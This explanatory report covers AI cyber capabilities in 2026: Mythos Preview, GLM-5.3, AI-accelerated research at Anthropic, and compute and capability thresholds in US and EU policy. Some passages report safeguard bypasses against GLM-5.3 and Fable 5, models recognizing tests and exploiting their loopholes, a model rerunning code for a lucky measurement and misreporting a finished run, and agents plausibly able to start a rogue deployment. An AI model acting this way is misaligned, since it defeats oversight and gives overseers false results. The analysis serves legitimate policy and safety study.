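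Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of them. This is much worse than the 89% agreement in Anthropic's first sample of reports. Maintainers may know that other parts of a program make a flaw harder to reach, but they also have some reason to play down problems in their own software.

The unreported findings are a risk because some attackers can probably find the same flaws. In November, Anthropic had almost 33,000 possible flaws that it had not yet passed on. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report arrived, which suggests that other people can find the same flaws as Anthropic.

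### The case for attackers

A defender has to protect everything because an attacker may need only one opening. Suppose an organization runs 200 programs with known flaws and has a 99% chance of patching each one in time. If missing one patch doesn't affect the chance of missing another, the chance of patching all 200 in time is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A small improvement, to 99.9% for each program, raises that to about 82%.

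This arithmetic exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because one open flaw rarely gives access to everything. An intruder usually has to complete a long series of steps, and defenders can stop the attack if they notice any of them. The simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over had no active defenders, so that test favored the attacker.

Slow updates are a more persistent problem. Maintainers have released the 629 patches in Anthropic's table, but many users may not have installed them. The US government's cybersecurity agency now recommends patching some of the most dangerous flaws within three days. A cloud company may manage that, but a hospital may first have to check that the update won't interrupt patient-care equipment.

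Attackers also benefit as exploit development becomes cheaper. Before 2026, few people could write a working browser exploit, and they were expensive to hire. A model that does the work unaided lets people without that skill produce exploits. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and said that some might release them without adequate safeguards.

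### GLM-5.3 and the spread of exploit skill

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and released its parameters about two weeks later, nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. In July, CAISI had found that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was behind Kimi K3 at developing exploits.

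According to Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, every gain came from post-training the same base model used for GLM-5.2, not from an increase in size. The model's scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled, and Z.ai wrote that the ability had "developed faster than we expected". Kimi K3.1 Pro's jump in exploit skill also came from further training of an existing model.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open models are dangerous. They conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits without human help. In their tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic's test of its own safeguards is weak evidence that they are better, but the finding that GLM-5.3's are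 weak has independent support. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 simulated attacks that the testing firm Irregular gave it, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

Better refusals would only partly limit misuse, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it or run it without the developer's filters. Z.ai can improve the safeguards on its own online service, but it can't make people use that service rather than a downloaded copy.

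GLM-5.3 is probably still weaker than Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's security index. Counting back from August, that means early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came about five months after Mythos Preview, but that doesn't mean open-weight models caught up in that time. The gap does seem to be shrinking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

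In Irregular's simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model still trails the leaders. To succeed, it had to move between machines in a simulated network, recover from failed attempts and obtain the target data. Among closed models, Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, in December 2025.

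Irregular's separate test of finding vulnerabilities gave a less reliable result. The firm added flaws to well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs the firm reviewed, code the model remembered from training had contributed to the answer. Remembering the original program can help a model spot an added flaw, but not one that was always there. High scores on such tests may therefore overstate how many previously unknown flaws GLM-5.3 could find. The simulated attacks are less affected by this problem, because a model can't get through an unfamiliar network just by remembering a program's code.

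### What has happened in real attacks

The best data so far cover the first half of 2026. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) checked 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI against a database of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The database included 14 of them, or 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities.

| Measure | Earlier period | First half of 2026 |
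|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws with attacks on or before the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |
| Growth in published flaws over the previous six months | – | 45% |
| Growth in known exploited flaws over the previous six months | – | 10% |

The number of published flaws therefore grew much faster than the number that attackers used. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025. The shorter median is a warning sign, though, because users had less time to update.

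These figures are better evidence of what happens to flaws that defenders find than of how attackers use AI. An attacker who finds a flaw with a model has no reason to report it or credit the model. Exploitation also often comes to light months later, and the data end before GLM-5.3 came out. The security company Recorded Future (2026) studied the attacks themselves and concluded that most of the AI-enabled ones it observed in the same period added to existing methods and were not fully autonomous.

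Garrity concluded that, for now, giving defenders access to advanced models was more likely to strengthen software than to let attackers find flaws first. Garrity left open whether attacks would increase as such models spread.

### Restricted or open release

Restricted access gives some defenders an early start but leaves most out. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The company chose members whose software many others depend on, so the benefit extends well beyond those members, but a private company still decides who gets protection first.

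Z.ai used this point to defend open release, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, without depending on a few companies that keep their models closed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a good example, in which Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the intrusion by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

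Each argument is right about some defenders. Open models help organizations that can search and repair their own code, such as Hugging Face. They do little for a hospital that depends on others to write and test its updates, and which faces the same better-equipped attackers. Browser makers and cloud companies can repair their software and deliver updates themselves, so they probably gain from strong models under either policy. Volunteer projects and organizations that update slowly are the most likely to lose, at least until they have dealt with the flaws in existing software.

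Restricted release seems the better first step for a model far ahead of anything public, because a developer can widen access later but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. This argument weakens as soon as an open-weight model of similar ability exists. From then on, restrictions mainly hold back defenders, since determined attackers can use the open model.

The early period also has to be long enough for people to fix flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai evaluated the model's safety with selected security partners for two weeks before releasing its parameters. Open-source maintainers took about that long, on average, to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

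## Models that help build their successors

AI companies use their own models to write the software that trains the next ones. When a model suddenly gets better at programming, its developer's research team also works faster, so one jump could bring the next one sooner. At the end point, a model would design and train its own successor without human help, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it hasn't reached this point and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

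### How the loop works and where it can stall

The loop has five steps:

1. Researchers think of a change to a model's design, data or training method.
2. A model writes the code for a small experiment, runs it and repairs the errors.
3. Researchers interpret the result and decide which changes to try on a larger scale.
4. The changes that work go into the next training run. If one of them gives the same ability for half the training compute, it has the same effect as doubling the compute.
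5. The new model is a better programmer and perhaps a better judge of ideas, so the next round goes faster.

A shortage of chips can limit experiments even when someone writes the code quickly. Models can ease this shortage by making training code more efficient. On one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up 52-fold, according to Tom's Hardware. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to get a fourfold speed-up. But the code for a company's largest training runs probably has much less waste left to remove, because engineers have already worked hard on it.

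Models are weaker at judging results and choosing what to try next. When Anthropic asked 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Its reported weaknesses included handling week-long tasks with unclear goals, checking its own work, and sensing which ideas are worth pursuing. In one optimization task, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly to repeat the same code until it got a lucky measurement. In another Anthropic study, of 129 cases, models proposed a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked these cases because the human's choice left room for improvement.

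Much of a researcher's work isn't programming at all. Anthropic reported that its staff each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, while admitting that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. A note from METR (2026) gives a formula for turning faster coding into faster research:

research speed-up = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g is how much faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Suppose coding took half the time and is now eight times as fast. If extra code can't replace other work at all (σ = 0), research goes 1.8 times as fast, and this rises to 2.8 as σ approaches 1. With σ = 0, even instant coding could only double the speed of research. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, says others at METR disagree with its assumptions.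 The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

The last obstacle is diminishing returns, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose one gain in ability takes 12 months, and each gain makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each new gain takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, so progress speeds up. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, they take 14, 17 and 21 months. Progress then slows even though the models help more each time, because the work required grows faster than the speed of research.

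### Why fourfold productivity need not double progress

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its technical staff thought Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, because promising ideas still need large experiments to confirm them. It thought staff productivity would have to rise roughly 40-fold to double progress alone.

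The fourfold figure came from an informal poll with 130 responses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that respondents chose from a list of answers and saw an example that could have influenced them. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for similar reasons, including its small sample and question framing.

Ryan Greenblatt disputed the 40-fold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt used a strict definition of the gain, in which a fourfold speed-up is worth as much to the company as having everyone do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings, with no AI. Hiring four times as many people would be worth much less. About two-thirds of AI progress, in Greenblatt's estimate, comes from better methods and one-third from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect.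 With computing for experiments held fixed, this gives

speed of progress = 2/3 × s^a + 1/3

where s is the speed of the staff and a is the weight of their work relative to experiments. Greenblatt's best guess for a is 0.55, but 0.3 and 0.7 are also somewhat plausible.

| Weight of staff work (a) | Speed of progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
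| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 4 times |

Anthropic's 40-fold requirement corresponds to a weight of about 0.25, just below Greenblatt's range. So the two estimates differ mainly in how much they assume experiments slow research, unless Anthropic's poll measured something looser than Greenblatt's definition. Greenblatt suspected it did, and guessed that the staff were working only about 1.55 times as fast. By the formula, that would speed up progress by just under 20%.

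### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR gave a much higher figure in its assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

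METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

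With models from all developers included, the acceleration is only 1.4-fold. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

The assessment is also relevant to whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise at the old pace, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. That makes a faster trend more likely than it seemed in April, though the index is less reliable for the highest scores because many of its benchmarks are nearly saturated.

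METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from people working faster with AI.

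Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is sensible, especially if the information describes methods that work, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

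If METR is right, Anthropic's staff must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would need to work four to nine times as fast to double progress at first, and perhaps ten times as fast by now, because the easier improvements have already been made. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The staff informally report about a 12-fold gain, which is close to Cotra's estimate but only weak support, since the April poll showed how loosely people answer such questions.

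### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

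In an August report, Anthropic said the acceleration was less than twofold. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking they had not. Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the decision depended on judgment as much as on data.

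Anthropic changed its position while preparing to sell shares to the public. On October 26, it warned in its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On November 9, it wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

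There is a good reason to act on expectations, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research behind the tested models is months old. But Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company selling shares also has a reason to describe its progress as fast, though it can face legal penalties for misleading investors. The announcement shows that Anthropic takes the loop seriously but adds little public evidence that the loop is compounding.

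### Mistakes that models still make

Examples from daily work at Anthropic make models look less capable of working alone. Mythos Preview did so well on the company's automated research tasks that Anthropic can no longer use them to rule out a large speed-up, yet the company judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. In one session, the model wrote a tutorial on adapting speed improvements from one kind of AI chip to another. The user caught four factual errors and twice asked for fact-checking, but still found errors afterward. The model also reported that a training run had finished, after mistaking the target for the progress so far. It could reach the right answer when questioned, but it had not checked its claims before writing them.

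In another session, a user asked whether the Claude API accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident but contradictory answers, citing outdated documentation from memory for the second. A simple test settled the question, but the model ran it only when the user told it to.

These mistakes are consistent with METR's findings. A researcher can save weeks by having an agent program an experiment, even if someone has to check the agent's conclusions. Anthropic also chose the examples to show the model's limitations, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But the examples suggest that research judgment still limits how much models can help build their successors. Faster programming can allow many more experiments, but if people must still supply most of the good ideas, each further improvement in programming will help less.

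### Short and long timelines

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months, which is often called an intelligence explosion. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

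In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecaster had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

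METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues combined the doubling in that assessment with the 80% credited to AI to get a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched it, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. That date is shaky because it relies on rare runs of a model that had just made a large error. But their simpler methods, which don't depend on those runs, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

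Forecasts from before METR's report allow more time. In the April post from Redwood Research, Greenblatt's median forecast was that AI would match people at AI research in five years, or about 2031. Greenblatt wrote that a real fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff would cut this to perhaps two and a half years. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate is also a reason to expect parity sooner. The shorter forecasts assume that research judgment will keep improving quickly and that a shortage of computing power won't cancel the gains. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

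### What would show that the loop is compounding

Progress at twice the old pace could be a one-time gain from better tools. The loop is compounding if the time between equal gains in ability keeps shrinking over several generations of models, after allowing for growth in computing and staff. It would be strong evidence of compounding if Anthropic's pace rose from twice to three times the old one by late 2027 without faster growth in computing or staff. A pace that stayed at twice the old one would be harder to interpret because, as Cotra points out, ideas get harder to find, so AI may have to contribute more each year just to maintain it.

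A company could measure AI's share of the gain directly by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others a year-old model, with the same computing budget. It would then count how many of each group's improvements still work in a large training run. An outside tester could ask each new model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the model can't have seen. If models regularly matched the human methods, research judgment would probably no longer limit the loop.

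In September, Anthropic proposed that leading developers report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is among the easiest of these inputs to verify. None of these three measures shows how quickly methods are improving. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of that, but they are among the figures the company redacted.

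## What should governments watch: training compute or tested ability?

Ganguli and colleagues, whose 2022 paper warned of abrupt jumps, followed it with advice for governments. In a memo that September, they asked for more computing power for universities, better public tools for testing models, and research on abrupt jumps. They also wanted people to share what they knew about red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and officials to try new kinds of oversight. They did not propose a limit on the size of models.

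Since then, the European Union and California have adopted compute thresholds, and AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, which are tested levels of ability at which extra safeguards or duties apply. The US government has also used capability thresholds since June 2026.

### Compute thresholds in law

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
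| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Further duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | None | Publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| Status in late 2026 | Duties apply to new models since August 2025, and the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
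| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for the larger companies |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". A developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model that took less compute. California's threshold is 10^26. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that an earlier federal threshold was the same, as is the one in a bill now before Congress.

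With 10 trillion training tokens, the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^25 for one with 200 billion. The EU threshold falls between them, at about 167 billion parameters. The size changes a great deal with the amount of training data:

| Training data | Parameters at the EU threshold | Parameters at California's threshold |
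|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 289 billion | 913 billion |
| 10 trillion tokens | 167 billion | 1.67 trillion |
| 1,875 tokens per parameter, as for Llama 3 8B | 30 billion | 94 billion |

The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The EU Act makes use of this by requiring developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

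Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that speed. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 such chips for about a month, or 10,000 chips for more than nine months. Someone has to buy, house and power them, so an inspector can compare the compute a developer reports with its invoices and electricity bills. The check costs little, and the inspector doesn't need to know anything about hacking or biology.

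### What a compute count leaves out

De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", because judging models by compute can overestimate or underestimate their risk. GPT-4.5 took more compute to train than GPT-5 but is weaker, so a compute threshold between the two would have applied the extra duties only to GPT-4.5.

Post-training is the biggest problem for compute thresholds. Both laws count the compute used in post-training, but that may be very little. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, so it would have pushed the model over a threshold only if the model was already within about 4% of it. Once a model is over the threshold, more post-training doesn't change its legal status. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have the same base model, and whichever side of a threshold that model falls on, the compute count would hardly have reflected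 the rise in exploit success from 33% to 81%.

Neither law counts the compute that users pay for when they run a model. AISI let Claude Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens in each attempted attack on a simulated company network. The model was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. For the worked example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, processing 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/300,000 of its training compute. An attacker can therefore gain a good deal of extra ability by buying too little compute for regulators to notice.

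Models trained with less compute also catch up over time. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, 10^25 FLOP could be enough to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP between 15 months and just over three years earlier. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch. Lowering the threshold every year would catch them, but it would also bring in many more developers, including some with few resources for paperwork.

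Despite these objections, a compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers should report to the government and test their models, because the first model with a dangerous new ability will probably come from one of the largest training runs. It is a poor way to decide which models are too dangerous to release, and it does little to help governments track an ability as it spreads to smaller models.

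### Capability thresholds in company policy

A capability threshold avoids several of these problems because it is based on what a model can do. If a model can write working browser exploits, it doesn't matter whether the skill came from its size, post-training or long computation at the time of use. The threshold also stays relevant as training becomes more efficient.

Most capability thresholds so far are in policies that companies wrote for themselves. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Few jurisdictions require such policies by law. A typical policy names a dangerous ability, describes how the company will test for it, and commits the company to certain safeguards if a model has that ability.

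Under its policy, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview for four risks: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, harmful actions by the model itself, and a dramatic acceleration of research. Testers ran automated tests on several versions saved during training. They also tested a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals, because a model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is. Anthropic took the highest score from any version. Specialists then wrote up the evidence, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

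Even with all this evidence, it can be hard to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background. Anthropic found it difficult to say whether Mythos Preview had done so, and applied the safeguards anyway. For the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons and expert teams, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to design attack scenarios with the model's help. None produced a plan without critical flaws, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold.

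Earlier versions of the policy tied each threshold to a fixed level of safeguards, so the required safeguards depended largely on whether a test could rule out an ability. The February 2026 version puts more weight on an overall judgment of risk. This is probably more realistic, since many tests no longer give clear results, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company followed its policy.

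The four risks did not include hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold the model from the public. Anthropic wrote that its policy did not require it to do so. It had tested the model's security skills and took the results seriously, but a company under more commercial pressure could have released the same model without breaking a similar policy.

### How government testers work

Britain's AISI has tested models for hacking skills since 2023. It began by asking chatbots questions, then moved to "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview has since solved 73% of them. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, so AISI also built its simulated networks.

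The tests don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm in those networks. AISI expects such tests to stop distinguishing between the best models, and is planning new ones with monitoring and live responses to attacks.

The American counterpart, CAISI, has published less about the leading American models. De Mooy reports that the administration told CAISI in June to stop issuing public assessments. Yet it published results with AISI on Kimi K3 in July, and its own results on GLM-5.3 in September. Both are Chinese open-weight models, so the instruction may have covered only American ones. Alternatively, officials may have changed their minds.

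Government testers can use classified knowledge of real attacks and have no product to sell. They also see models from competing companies. But they can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

### Where tests fall short

Tests measure a model that already exists, and by then it may be in use. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its own staff after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. It was the company's first such review. Many of the other tests take longer than a day.

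It is also difficult to show that a model can't do something. If a model fails every one of n independent attempts, the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a model fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A tester needs about 300 straight failures to bring that upper limit below 1%. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per run on ExploitBench, so 300 runs on a single flaw would cost about $61,000, and a complex program may have hundreds of flaws. Partial credit helps because it lets a tester see how close the failed attempts came.

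Other problems would remain even with unlimited attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Testers can also make mistakes. Anthropic found oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model. Nobody can write a test for an ability nobody has thought of, either. General-purpose challenges help somewhat, because a model that suddenly does well at many unfamiliar tasks deserves a closer look.

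Access is the most practical limit, and in 2026 some outsiders got more of it than before. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information on how the companies used them. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. METR could not have learned from any public benchmark how the companies monitored their agents. But all four companies took part by choice, and any of them could decline next time.

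### The American order of June 2026

The Trump administration began by removing rules on AI, but by May 2026 it was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change largely to models that find security flaws, beginning with Mythos. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* relies on tested ability and mentions no amount of compute. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking skills and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before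 they share the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps select.

The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse addresses the shortage of people to fix flaws, which held back Project Glasswing.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen considers the definition of a covered model the most important part of the order and the hardest to carry out. The administration reportedly settled on a framework in August. It had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

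Governments have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which methods worry the government. De Mooy replies that governments can publish thresholds while keeping their methods secret. American export rules long listed the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that required a license, while the government kept its methods of assessing the technology classified. A similar rule for AI could name the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review without revealing the tests.

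The order also has the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that there is no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out independent assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. An extra assessment would take time, though, and the government has at most 30 days.

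Researchers at IAPS, an institute for AI policy, argue that the tests should also cover biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and that the NSA should examine models a company never plans to release. Companies use their best models internally first, so under a framework that counts from the release date, the government will learn of those models late or not at all.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

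Ten days after Trump signed the order, and before the framework existed, the Commerce Department turned to export-control law instead. Its June 12 directive barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the ban included people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

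A weak safeguard led to the controls. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that security researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's restrictions and used it to look for vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, and Mythos 5 went only to American organizations the government had approved.

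Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted for trusted partners. Because they took the same compute to train and have the same underlying ability, neither a compute threshold nor an ability threshold could have distinguished them. The risk to the public depended on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, so governments need to test how easily someone can get around a model's safeguards as well as what the model can do.

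Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision the next day. The government had acted without a formal test or agreed threshold, and after customers had begun to rely on the models. Its existing quarrel with Anthropic also made its motive hard to judge. These are fair complaints about the process, but they don't show that the concern was baseless, since Anthropic itself says that Amazon's method got past the safeguards.

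### Is this licensing?

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to licensing. He points out that the government now sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when a company may release a model to the public, and that after what happened to Anthropic, its requests carry an implied threat. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but he wants Congress to grant that power, with public disclosure and court review.

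The order's text supports the opposite view. It makes participation voluntary and rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. On this reading, the export controls were a separate emergency measure and OpenAI simply agreed to a request.

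Both descriptions fit the facts, one as a matter of law and the other as a matter of behavior. No law requires a developer to get approval, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose two products for 19 days has a strong reason to ask for it. There would be stronger evidence that the framework is voluntary if a company had refused a request and released its model without consequences, but no company seems to have tried.

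The dispute shows more clearly that the current system lacks features that formal licensing normally has. A license applicant can usually read the criteria, find out how long a decision will take and appeal it. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based". De Mooy proposes a time limit for review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

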